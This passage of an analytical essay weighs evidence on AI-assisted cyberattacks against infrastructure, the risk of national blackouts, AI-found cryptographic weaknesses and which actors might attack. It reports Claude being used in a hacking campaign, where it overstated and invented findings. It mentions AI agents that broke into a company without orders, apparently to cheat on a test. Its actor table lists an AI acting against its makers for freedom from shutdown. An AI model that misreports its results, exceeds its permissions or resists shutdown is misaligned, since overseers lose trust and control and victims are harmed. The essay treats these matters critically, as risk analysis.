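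Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the "tactical" work. In one of its examples, the AI spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The person therefore accounted for at most about 14% of the working time, based on ten minutes of review for one hour of AI work. But working time doesn't measure importance, because choosing which government agency to spy on may take a minute and the rest of the operation depends on that choice.

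Outside experts doubted the figure. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that some thought Anthropic had probably inflated the AI's independence and played down the human role. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* describes similar doubts. Anthropic said it had worked out the AI's share from the speed, number and pattern of requests, but it published no data that would let anyone else check.

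The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant who complained about the lack of technical traces that other organisations could have used to look for the same attackers. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told a worried US senator that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want rules written in their own favour. Meta competed with Anthropic, which sells AI for cyber defence, so both had an interest in how people saw the incident.

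The exact percentage deserves little weight. Anthropic reported a pace of several operations a second, which is too fast for a person typing but not for ordinary scanning software. The broader claim that AI did most of the hands-on work is easier to believe, especially now that several governments have reported attacks by AI agents.

Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* called the attack "fully automated", but according to Anthropic, people had to approve the main steps. They also had to check the results, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

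SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reported that Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company published no evidence for this, so outsiders can't check it. The known harm is the theft of information, and Anthropic reported no sabotage. Some of the spying may have continued, because there were signs that the hackers had passed their access on to other teams. Axios points out that Chinese hackers had already kept access to a lot of American critical infrastructure for years without this kind of help.

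### The summer of 2026

In August 2026, news reports often grouped attacks on American water systems with the shutdown of a British power plant and a US warning about AI-written attack scripts. Only the warning contains evidence that attackers used AI.

The water attacks were the most widespread. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) saw hackers target more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems in July. At least 12 states reported attacks, and in Minnesota hackers attacked 30 community water systems in late July. The most common targets were PLCs, the small computers that run pumps and valves, which utilities had left reachable from the internet.

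The hackers did not necessarily get into every system they targeted, and CISA said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. But some had physical effects. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that hackers affected the water pressure in some towns, where officials told people to boil their water as a precaution. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) describes groups linked to Iran as the suspected attackers.

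These accounts contain no evidence that the hackers used AI against the water systems. SecureWorld mentions AI only where a security executive talks about what it can do for attackers in general. Another expert in the article compared the July attacks to a 2023 attack on the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, where hackers got into equipment that still had its default password. AI models were much worse at hacking then, so attackers evidently don't need AI to do this.

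On 19 August 2026, five US agencies (the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) issued advisory AA26-231A, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. They reported that attackers were using AI to write scripts (short programs) for attacking Siemens PLCs in the United States. The attackers were most interested in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

AI's role was to write code. The agencies did not describe AI agents choosing targets or running attacks, so people presumably did the rest. The agencies thought the attackers were mainly gathering information and preparing for later sabotage. The attackers had read data from some controllers and written data to them, but the agencies reported no damage. They listed accidents, broken equipment and interrupted services only as possible results of someone taking over a controller. They named no attacker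 and did not explain how they knew that AI had written the scripts.

In November 2025, Google had already reported that Russian military hackers were using AI to write malicious scripts for use against Ukraine. The August advisory added evidence that attackers were now aiming AI-written attack code at industrial controllers.

The same people may have been behind the water attacks and the activity in the advisory. US agencies said in July that hackers linked to Iran were targeting PLCs from several makers, including Siemens (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*). Sabin reports that the kind of device in the advisory played a key role in the water attacks. But these controllers are common enough that two groups could easily have picked the same ones. Even if one group did both, it might not have used its AI-written scripts on the water systems.

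Less is known about the British plant. *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (Irish Times, 2026) describes it as a small generator that was down for four days in July. According to *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (Stan, 2026), the story came from the *Telegraph*, which blamed hackers linked to Iran. Some later coverage was more careful about who was responsible, including *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026), which refers to "suspected Iranian hackers".

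The damage stayed local. The British government said the country's energy system was never at risk, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Iran-linked Cyberattackers Shut Down a UK Power Plant for Four Days* (2026). Ynet's *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days* (2026) reports that people believe the attack was the first of its kind. That presumably means the first in Britain, since hackers had cut power in Ukraine about a decade earlier.

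Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, a company that sells security for industrial equipment, told Sabin he had "medium confidence" that the same attackers were behind the British and American incidents. He also said it was still unclear what type of plant was involved and which devices the hackers had reached. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the hackers switched the plant off or its operators did so as a precaution. Sabin's article is about AI, but it contains no evidence that AI helped cause the shutdown.

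### The Swiss cases

The evidence from Switzerland is firmer, because a government agency has confirmed both the break-ins and the use of AI agents. The National Cyber Security Centre announced its first such cases on 24 November 2026 in *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*. Its director, Florian Schütz, gave the numbers two days later in an interview with the public broadcaster SRF. *Swiss cyber chief* (Constantin, 2026) reports five confirmed attacks, four of which succeeded. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded.

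The agency's first notice said that every known attack had succeeded, and nobody has explained why the count changed. The four-out-of-five figure is also a poor guide to how often such attacks work, because victims are more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt, and the smaller companies in this group reported voluntarily.

According to the NCSC, AI agents of the kind used in these attacks can look for weaknesses, choose tools, judge the results and plan their next step. If a defence stops them, they can switch to another known method. The agency did not say how much of this the agents in the five cases did without help. Someone must at least have started them, and probably chose the victims too.

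Schütz said there had been no major outages. The notice refers only to the victims' IT systems, so there is no sign that the agents reached machinery such as pumps or switches. The agency has not named the victims and doesn't know who the attackers were. It also hasn't published technical details, so outsiders can't check how much the AI contributed.

### The American guidance

A few days later, the US agency CISA reported similar attacks in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated 30 November. It said it had responded to "numerous incidents" in which attackers used AI agents, involving federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. The alert describes the tools as using "super intelligence (SI) agents", but these are ordinary language models connected to hacking software, not the superintelligence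 in Bostrom's scenario.

CISA did not say how many incidents there were, and a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto 2026) links such tools to recent breaches at the CIA, the Treasury and the College Board, which runs university entrance exams. The FBI issued its own advice on protecting critical infrastructure the same week (Zurier 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*).

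Other evidence points to a real increase in attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, some of which caused downtime for online services, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Companies that help hacking victims told Reuters that they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. Those figures cover all breaches, so AI may account for only part of the increase.

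Precautions can also interrupt services. After finding AI agents at work in its systems, the Canadian government said it might take some public websites and services offline while it installed security updates.

### What AI changed, and what it didn't

The clearest change is speed. Greig reports that Canadian officials dealt with attacks in which the attackers went from choosing a target to gaining high-level access to its cloud systems in less than three hours. The Swiss agency now tells companies to install critical updates for internet-facing systems within 24 hours. Even a company that met this deadline could be too late to stop an attack that fast.

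AI also lets a few people attack many targets at once. If a person spends ten minutes reviewing each hour of an AI's work, as in the slowest case in Anthropic's first example, that person could run about six intrusions at once. Checking for invented results would lower that number, while more reliable models would raise it. According to Otto, Italy's cybersecurity agency has seen attacks in which one AI agent assigned work to five others, and together they broke into large numbers of systems within hours.

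It is harder to judge how much AI reduces the skill an attacker needs. Mueller told Sabin that hackers might once have had to buy an industrial controller or study its manuals before they could attack it, and that AI now shortens that work. The FBI says that one of the new tools lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets. But the tools take some skill to run. Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint told Otto that people on Russian-language forums were "asking for tutors, offering to work for free to learn". He expects the bigger change to come if criminals start renting out ready-to-use AI attack services.

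Attackers still mostly exploit the same weaknesses. CISA says the AI tools change neither the attackers' techniques nor the flaws they target, and its advice is mostly what security experts already recommended, such as installing updates promptly and keeping machines off the internet where possible. There may be exceptions. Amazon reported in November that Chinese hackers had allegedly used an AI tool to discover a previously unknown flaw while breaking into universities in Asia.

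Many old weaknesses remain because their owners haven't been required to fix them or don't know about them. Under President Biden, the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to make water utilities take basic security measures, but withdrew the requirement after states and industry groups challenged it in court. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warn that the owner of a controller may not know that an outside contractor has left it exposed. Hackers could already reach such equipment without AI, but AI makes it quicker to find and attack.

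It is less clear whether AI has made it easier to do serious physical damage after a break-in. Brian Proctor runs Frenos, the company that tested how well AI models plan such attacks. He told Greig that the activity in the August advisory was the first half of a sabotage operation, and that the second half "is cheap once the first half is done". His view conflicts with Help Net Security's argument that few attackers know which command would wreck a plant. AI agents are not known to have tried to damage machinery in any confirmed attack, so we can't yet tell from real attacks who is right.

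## Could an AI-driven cyberattack cripple a state?

A cyberattack could plausibly cut off power or payments across much of a country for hours or days, and AI makes such an attack easier to prepare. No cyberattack has caused disruption on that scale for months. That would be much harder, because attackers would have to disable systems faster than people could repair them.

### From a break-in to collapse

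People who warn that hackers could cripple a state may have any of four outcomes in mind:

- a break-in, in which attackers get into a network but services keep running
- a local outage, in which one plant, company or region loses a service
- a national outage, in which most of a country loses a service for hours or days
- a lasting collapse, in which essential services stay down across a country for weeks or months

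The confirmed attacks by AI agents in 2026 were break-ins, and the only confirmed disruption they caused was some downtime for online services. People working without such agents had already caused more serious disruption.

| Attack | What it did | How long it lasted | Nearest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, about 2009–10 | Wrecked roughly 1,000 uranium centrifuges | Months, in secret | Local damage |
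| Ukrainian grid, December 2015 | Cut power to about 225,000 customers | Several hours | Local outage |
| Ukrainian grid, December 2016 | Cut about a fifth of Kyiv's power | About an hour | Local outage |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Wiped computers in Ukraine and around the world | Days to weeks | National outage of some services |
| Iranian petrol stations, October 2021 | Disabled about 80% of more than 4,300 stations | Days | National outage of one service |
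| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | Cut remote control of at least 30 wind and solar farms and stopped a turbine at a heating plant | Briefly, at the heating plant | Local outage |

Most experts believe that the United States and Israel wrote Stuxnet, which damaged a single enrichment plant. Iran replaced the centrifuges and carried on enriching uranium.

In 2015, hackers switched off more than 50 substations belonging to three Ukrainian power companies, according to *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) by CyOTE, a US programme on protecting operational technology. If each customer was a household of two or three people, about 560,000 people lost power, or 1.3% of the population. E-ISAC, an American industry body, rated the effect on Ukraine's whole power system "low" in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), though it expected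 the three companies to disagree.

NotPetya did far more economic damage. Russian military hackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian tax software, and it spread from there to companies in many countries. BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, puts the cost at more than $10 billion. The chairman of the shipping company Maersk later said that staff worked by hand while the company reinstalled 45,000 computers in ten days, and that shipping volumes fell by only 20%. BlueDot therefore overstates the disruption when it writes that the attack brought Maersk to a halt for a week.

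Iran's petrol stations are the clearest case of a single service failing across a country. In *The End of the Gray Zone*, Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) attribute the 2021 attack on the stations to Israel, which has not confirmed it. They also blame Israel for a second attack in December 2023, which disabled about 70% of the stations even though Iran had had two years to improve its defences.

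The Polish attacks came during snowstorms just before New Year. CERT Polska, the national team that handles such incidents, compares them to arson in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) because the attackers wanted only to destroy. The attackers tried to wipe the computers of a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers, but its security software blocked them. The wind and solar farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating. CERT Polska found that the national grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 had stopped.

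An attack on a second heating plant, which serves 50,000 people, stopped a turbine. The plant's operators reacted quickly enough to keep the heat on, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). Investigators needed more than three months to work out how the attackers had reached the machinery.

### Why the damage was usually limited

Attackers have needed a lot of preparation to cause a short disruption. CyOTE traces the groundwork for the 2015 attack in Ukraine back to May 2014, so the hackers may have spent 19 months preparing an outage that lasted a few hours.

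Attackers spend much of that time learning about the target, because plants differ in their equipment, software and settings. Even small differences can stop an attack. At some of the Polish wind and solar farms, a control computer survived because its password was different from the one the attackers knew, and they failed to guess it.

Attackers also need to know how the physical process works. In 2017 hackers reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant with malicious software called Triton. BlueDot says the effort took two years. The hackers made a mistake, the safety system shut the plant down as designed, and investigators found the software. The security company Dragos later concluded that the hackers who cut Kyiv's power in 2016 had also intended lasting physical damage, but that errors in their software prevented it.

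Finally, staff can often restore a service by hand. Ukrainian engineers did so in 2015, when 30 of one company's substations went off for three hours, according to E-ISAC. This safeguard depends on having enough trained people. Substations like those at the Polish farms normally have nobody on site, so a crew would have to drive to each one.

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer has argued that hackers face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. An attack prepared quickly tends to be weak, and a powerful one is liable to escape their control, as NotPetya did when it spread far beyond Ukraine.

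### The argument that AI removes these limits

Bahrami and colleagues think the limits come mostly from a shortage of skilled people. In their view, an AI system could study many targets at once, notice when a password or program changes, and find a new way in whenever defenders closed an old one. An attacker would no longer depend on one prepared method still working on the day of the attack. Two of the five co-authors work for Dreadnode, a company that builds AI agents for hacking, so they have an interest in such agents being seen as powerful.

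Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* makes a similar case. It describes hypothetical agents that could do the work of tens of experienced hackers over several months, on a budget of at least $1 million, and extrapolates that they might be feasible before 2030. An attacker could send copies against every company in a sector at once. The article supports its case with research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, who found that Russian cyberattacks on Ukraine became cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion. The hackers had used up what they had prepared and couldn't replace it fast enough.

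AI companies take both parts of this argument seriously. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, reports that most members treat a model as dangerous if it could help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or could run a whole attack on its own. The Forum says its members have not agreed on how much help from a model counts as "significant".

The evidence so far covers only parts of the argument. One model has completed an attack on a simulated industrial plant in three of ten attempts, with no defenders present. Bahrami and colleagues concede that there is no complete public example of an AI-enabled campaign on a strategic scale. The 2021 attack on Iran's petrol stations took place before capable AI agents existed, so it is evidence of what skilled people can do without them.

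Their most useful idea is to compare the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. A simple formula shows why both matter:

sites out of action ≈ sites disabled per day × days needed to restore each one

If attackers disable one site a week and engineers restore each in half a day, an average of 0.07 sites are down at a time. If AI let the attackers disable ten a day, about five would be down, which is a serious problem but not a national collapse. With ten attacks a day and 90 days of repairs per site, the number would climb towards 900. So faster attacks alone might not cripple a state. Attackers would also have to cause damage that is slow to repair, which is what they have been least successful at.

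Bahrami and colleagues reply that enough repeated attacks could keep a grid offline for weeks without breaking any machinery. That is possible in principle. But after the first attack, the grid's owners would disconnect systems, change passwords and look for the intruders, so each new attack should be harder than the last.

### Defence, uncertainty and retaliation

Defenders can use AI too. In the final of a US government competition in 2025, AI systems found 86% of the flaws that organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, up from 37% a year earlier. They patched 68% of the planted flaws. The American Security Project's *Cloud of War* concludes that defenders are well placed to win if they act quickly, partly because infrastructure companies can afford far more computing power than most attackers. Some of its statistics look unreliable, but defenders do have the clear advantage of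 owning the network and being able to inspect all of it.

Bahrami and colleagues still expect AI to favour attackers for now. An attacker chooses the time and place and needs only one way in. Attackers can also run a model without restrictions, while a utility has to get new software through purchasing, testing and regulation. Just Security describes the eventual balance as unclear but raises concerns about small utilities and hospitals, which already struggle with basic security. Both are probably right that the balance will vary, since a large bank with its own AI tools may become safer while a rural water company becomes easier to attack.

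The effects of a cyberattack are also hard to predict. A US defence advisory board warned in 2017 that nobody could be as confident that stored cyber weapons would work as they could be with missiles. An update to the target's systems may disable a cyber weapon overnight. AI could keep checking that the attacker still has access, but it couldn't safely test the physical effect on the real plant, and a simulation may be wrong.

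Fear of retaliation gives states another reason to hold back. In 2022 the US government declined to rule out using nuclear weapons first, citing non-nuclear attacks that could do "strategic-level damage". A state that blacked out America for a month could not be sure that the response would be only digital. BlueDot argues that hackers can deny involvement and that identifying them takes months. But CERT Polska took only about a month to link the December 2025 attacks to a known hacking group, and governments would search much harder after a catastrophe.

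Restraint can't fully explain the limited damage, though. Russia had already chosen war in February 2022 when it tried to disable Ukraine's communications and energy systems with cyberattacks, and Ukraine recovered quickly. Russia then relied on missiles and drones to damage the grid. Cyberattacks have been more useful for supporting troops. Bahrami and colleagues give the example of Caracas, which briefly lost power in January 2026 as American forces entered Venezuela.

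Autonomous agents could also weaken restraint. Just Security points out that cyber operations have rarely led to serious escalation, in part because people could pause or cancel them. An agent that spread further than intended, perhaps into a system connected with nuclear weapons, might start a crisis before anyone could explain the mistake.

### Shared software and simultaneous failures

A country with many separate power companies has some protection because an attacker has to defeat each of them, but it can lose that protection if the companies use the same software.

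Suppose a country has ten power companies and suffers a national blackout if at least five fail together. During an attack, each has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more fail is about 0.16%, or one in 600.

Now suppose all ten use the same control software, and there is a 5% chance the attackers find a flaw in it that disables every company at once. Other causes make up the rest of each company's 10%. Each company's risk is the same as before, so a regulator who checked them one by one would see no difference, but the chance of a national blackout is now just over 5%, about 30 times as high.

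AI could raise the danger even without shared software. If it increased each company's independent risk of failure from 10% to 30%, the chance that at least five failed would be about 15%. These figures are invented, but they show that the national risk can grow much faster than the risk to any one company.

Several real incidents have spread through shared software or suppliers. NotPetya reached its first victims through one supplier's software update. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers with a faulty update, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. A month earlier, criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments, and one hospital trust later found that the delays had contributed to a patient's death.

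The Polish wind and solar farms had similar weaknesses. Every affected site had the same type of device between its network and the internet, and CERT Polska says that companies in the industry often reuse passwords across sites. One stolen password may therefore have given the attackers access to several sites.

Sharing software also has benefits, because a supplier can protect all its customers with one update when it fixes a flaw, and a small utility would probably write worse software than it can buy. Making sure that each site can run separately when the shared software fails, with offline backups and staff who practise manual control, is better protection than giving up sharing.

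### What a large blackout might look like

The best-known estimate comes from *Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge. In its scenario, an unidentified group hires hackers to attack the power grid of the north-eastern United States. The group spends many months preparing and gets into more than 100 sites. Protective relays, which disconnect equipment before it is damaged, stop the attack at 57% of the sites, but the attackers still damage 50 generators.

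Those 50 are about 7% of the nearly 700 generators that Lloyd's counts in the region, but 93 million people, almost 30% of the US population at the time, lose power. Suddenly losing the generators destabilises the grid, and companies shut down undamaged ones until they understand what has happened. In the main version, half the power is back within three days, while some areas wait up to two weeks. Repairs take a year. Deaths rise as health and safety systems fail, and water supplies are disrupted because the pumps need electricity.

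Lloyd's estimated the cost to the US economy at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. That is roughly 1.3% to 5.5% of a year's output, a severe loss but one the economy would survive.

The scenario is a stress test for insurers rather than a forecast. Its writers chose a severe outcome and then worked out its cost, so their figures don't show whether anyone could carry out the attack. They called it "improbable" but technologically possible, and placed it within the range of once-in-200-years events that insurers must be able to survive. They had no comparable attack from which to calculate that frequency.

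Accidents provide firmer evidence that a grid can fail on this scale and recover. In August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power after a combination of a software fault, overgrown trees and human error. Most had it back within two days. In April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, and engineers restored it within a day. Recovery was so fast mainly because neither accident destroyed many large machines.

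The best evidence about lasting collapse comes from Ukraine. By mid-2024 Russia had destroyed, damaged or captured more than half of the country's generating capacity, mostly with weapons that do much more lasting harm than any known cyberattack. Ukrainians have endured long power cuts, but their government, army and banks still work. They had help that another country might lack, including spare parts and electricity from their neighbours. If an attack hit those neighbours too, recovery could take much longer.

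### Finding flaws and fixing them

AI has made it much easier to find flaws in software. Bahrami and colleagues cite a February 2026 report that Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious flaws in widely used open-source programs. Some of those programs had already undergone millions of hours of automated testing.

Repair is slower because, once a flaw is found, somebody has to confirm it, write a patch, test it and get every owner to install it. AI can now do some of this work, but even in the 2025 competition, the systems patched fewer flaws than they found. Volunteers who maintain free software can also be overwhelmed by reports. The maintainers of cURL, a tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reporting flaws after people sent them large numbers of worthless AI-written reports.

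Industrial equipment is the hardest to repair, since some of it has to go offline to be updated. If a plant installs updates only at its yearly maintenance shutdown, a flaw found at a random time will stay open for six months on average. If AI doubles the rate at which flaws are found, the plant will have twice as many known, unrepaired flaws at any moment, unless it updates more often. Owners also don't always use the protection they have. Some of the Polish controllers could check that updates were genuine, but none of the affected sites had switched this feature on.

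The flaws AI finds already existed, and attackers can't use them once defenders have fixed them, so finding more doesn't necessarily increase the danger. In a letter signed in August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and others predicted more complicated AI attacks within months but also described a "defenders' window" for repairing old weaknesses, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Companies that sell AI have an interest in presenting it as the remedy, but their reasoning is sound for software that updates itself, such as browsers and phone operating systems. It is weaker for equipment that is rarely updated, such as a pump controller left untouched for ten years.

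### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Almost everyone relies on cryptography to keep messages secret and to check who sent a command or a software update. Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, lists bank logins, Wi-Fi networks and a city's power grid among the things it protects. A serious weakness in a widely used algorithm could therefore expose many organisations at once, even if the rest of their equipment were completely different.

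On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they have always existed. The companies did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

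This finding was more serious than earlier ones. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, had reported better attacks on a proposed signature method and on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which affected any system in use.

*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) quotes experts who said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The joint statement, issued two days later, doesn't contradict them, because a weakness may make a code easier to break than it should be but still far too hard for any existing computer. How much easier it has become in this case is not public.

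Governments have confirmed the main facts. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying the discovery is new and valid and "there is no immediate threat". His agency learned of it from the Americans through classified channels, and he did not say whether British experts had checked it themselves. He expects it to remain beyond criminals and in "the domain of national security". That should reassure people about their bank accounts, but it does not rule out attacks by hostile states, which are the attackers most able to threaten a whole country.

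The NSA and two other US agencies similarly said that AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. This wording does not rule out a limited threat now or a widespread one later. The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to the new standards.

Defenders also have to replace older cryptography before attackers can break it, and parts of that work are going well. According to Whitehouse, post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and reputable online services and devices that update themselves will switch without their users doing anything. Power and water companies may take much longer, because industrial controllers often stay in service for decades. Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is still the end of 2030. In the meantime,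 many attackers won't need to break encryption. The remote-access accounts at the Polish wind and solar farms required only a password, so a stolen one would have been enough to log in.

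## Who, or what, would carry out such an attack?

A major state could already attempt a drone massacre or a serious cyberattack, but it would have the most to lose. Groups that openly wanted mass death have lacked the means, though AI may supply some of the skills they don't have. An AI system might also attack for reasons of its own, though the AI agents that broke into a company without orders in July 2026 were apparently trying to cheat on a test.

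| Actor | What it could gain | What it lacks | What deters it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major state | Conquest, or control of its own people | A way to bring a million small drones to their victims, or to do digital damage that takes months to repair | Retaliation, including nuclear retaliation |
| Weaker state or a group it arms | Harm to a stronger enemy, with room for denial | Its own advanced AI, and often factories | Retaliation, if the enemy can tell who did it |
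| Terrorist group or individual | Deaths, fear and attention | Drones by the thousand and a safe place to prepare them | Arrest, and the greater reliability of simpler weapons |
| AI system acting against its makers' wishes | Freedom from people who could stop it | Hardware that keeps running without people | Shutdown if it fails |

None of these actors can build grey goo, so in that scenario they differ only in motive. A government that released it would destroy its own country. A cult that wanted the world to end might accept that, and so might an AI that didn't need living things.

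### Major states

*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, describes two reasons a government might want a huge drone force. A country with much better AI than its rivals might build millions or even billions of armed drones and defeat any army. A government might also use them to follow every citizen and crush dissent. Dictators now depend on soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, and drones would end that dependence. Amodei mainly fears that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

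Deterrence offers the least protection against a government that attacks its own people, because no other country is likely to risk a nuclear war on their behalf. In the gas attack on Halabja, for example, Iraq's government killed people who lived in Iraq.

Nuclear weapons are a much stronger deterrent between states, but Amodei isn't sure they would hold against a country with far superior AI. Such a country might find its enemy's nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect missile launches. It might also take control through surveillance and propaganda, so gradually that a nuclear response never seemed justified. He admits that perhaps none of this is feasible.

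Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other undemocratic governments with large data centres, and AI companies. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and supplies American defence and intelligence agencies, so he has an interest in how people see China. His ranking reflects each actor's power and past conduct, and isn't evidence that any of them plans a massacre.

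In cyberspace, states usually gain more from spying than from destruction, and a spy needs the victim's network to keep working. Just Security cites the Chinese intelligence officers who spent months inside US government networks and took the security-clearance files of millions of people, a theft discovered in 2015. A state might also hold such access in reserve for sabotage if war broke out. At least one major state openly wants AI agents for cyber operations. The White House's March 2026 cyber strategy promised to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for both defence and disruption.

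### Weaker states and the groups they arm

A weaker state can use drones to hurt a stronger enemy cheaply, and it can give them to an allied group and deny involvement. In June 2017 an Iranian-made armed drone attacked a US-led force near the border between Syria and Iraq. *Reaping the Whirlwind* (Plaw and Santoro, 2017) treats the incident as a sign that such groups could now use armed drones against states. Two years later, drones and missiles hit two Saudi oil sites and briefly halved the country's oil output. Yemen's Houthi movement, which Iran arms, claimed the attack. The American and Saudi governments blamed Iran itself but did not bomb it in response.

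Those attackers used a few dozen weapons at most, against large targets that could not move. A massacre would take thousands of drones, and a state that supplied so many would find it hard to deny its involvement.

Cyberattacks suit weaker states better because they don't require factories. Amodei notes that North Korea has no significant AI industry, but it could use an open-weight model, and a government with foreign-built data centres on its soil could seize them. According to Just Security, even a middling criminal group might eventually have the skills that only the most elite hackers at the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, have today.

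Deterrence weakens once a war has begun. In the summer of 2026, after the United States had attacked Iran, suspected Iran-linked hackers disrupted American water systems. The disruption stayed local, and nothing published so far establishes whether the hackers couldn't do more or chose not to.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which began as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s, is the best evidence of what a determined private group can do. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first said that he and his followers could prevent the apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. So at least one organisation has had a motive to release grey goo, even though such a motive sounds absurd for an army or a company.

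The Aum Shinrikyo cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Peter Bergen, a terrorism researcher, writes in CTC Sentinel (2026) that it recruited scientists and had hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. The man in charge of its biological weapons had done doctoral studies in virology. The cult made repeated biological attacks in the early 1990s, but they are not known to have harmed anyone. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people, by Bergen's count.

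In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) concluded from this that killing large numbers of people with biological weapons is considerably harder than many had claimed. Asahara instead decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

Aum's need for secrecy made its other problems worse. The cult avoided legitimate suppliers because it feared police could trace its purchases, so it had to use poorer materials. When police arrested three of its leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, the others assumed a raid was coming and dismantled their weapons facilities. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out most of the crimes themselves, and they kept turning to new projects, including earthquake machines and a plan to prospect for uranium in Australia. They also lacked the hands-on skill that comes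 from years of laboratory work with bacteria.

But the authorities did little to make secrecy difficult. After neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the biological attacks, police took samples but didn't test them until after the subway attack. Bleek thinks the cult failed as much because of its bungling as because the task was difficult, so a more competent group might get further.

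### Islamic State's drones

Unlike Aum, Islamic State controlled territory. At its height the group had around 30,000 fighters and ruled more people than live in New York City. It could work in the open, use captured factories and tax the population. Even so, CTC Sentinel describes its chemical weapons as crude, and the group never had an effective programme for weapons of mass destruction.

The Islamic State did better with drones. Rassler (2018), in *The Islamic State and Drones*, reports that it bought commercial drones and parts through at least 16 companies in at least seven countries, and adapted them to carry small bombs. It ran the programme like a bureaucracy, with standard forms for each flight. In the spring of 2017 it was carrying out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month in Iraq and Syria. An American general recalled that, earlier that year, 70 drones nearly halted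 the Iraqi army's advance within 24 hours.

The drones frightened people and injured many. A surgeon in Mosul estimated that his hospital treated at least ten victims a day. But military officials thought the bombings had killed only a little over a dozen people in all. At 60 to 100 bombings a month, four months would bring 240 to 400 bombings, or 20 to 33 per death if a dozen people died. These drones killed at roughly the same rate as Russia's long-range drones over Ukraine, although they were far smaller and had human pilots who could see their targets.

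Islamic State's drone campaign also depended on its territory. As the group lost ground, reported sightings of its drones fell to seven in September 2017. A group without territory would have to hide its workshops, which would keep them small.

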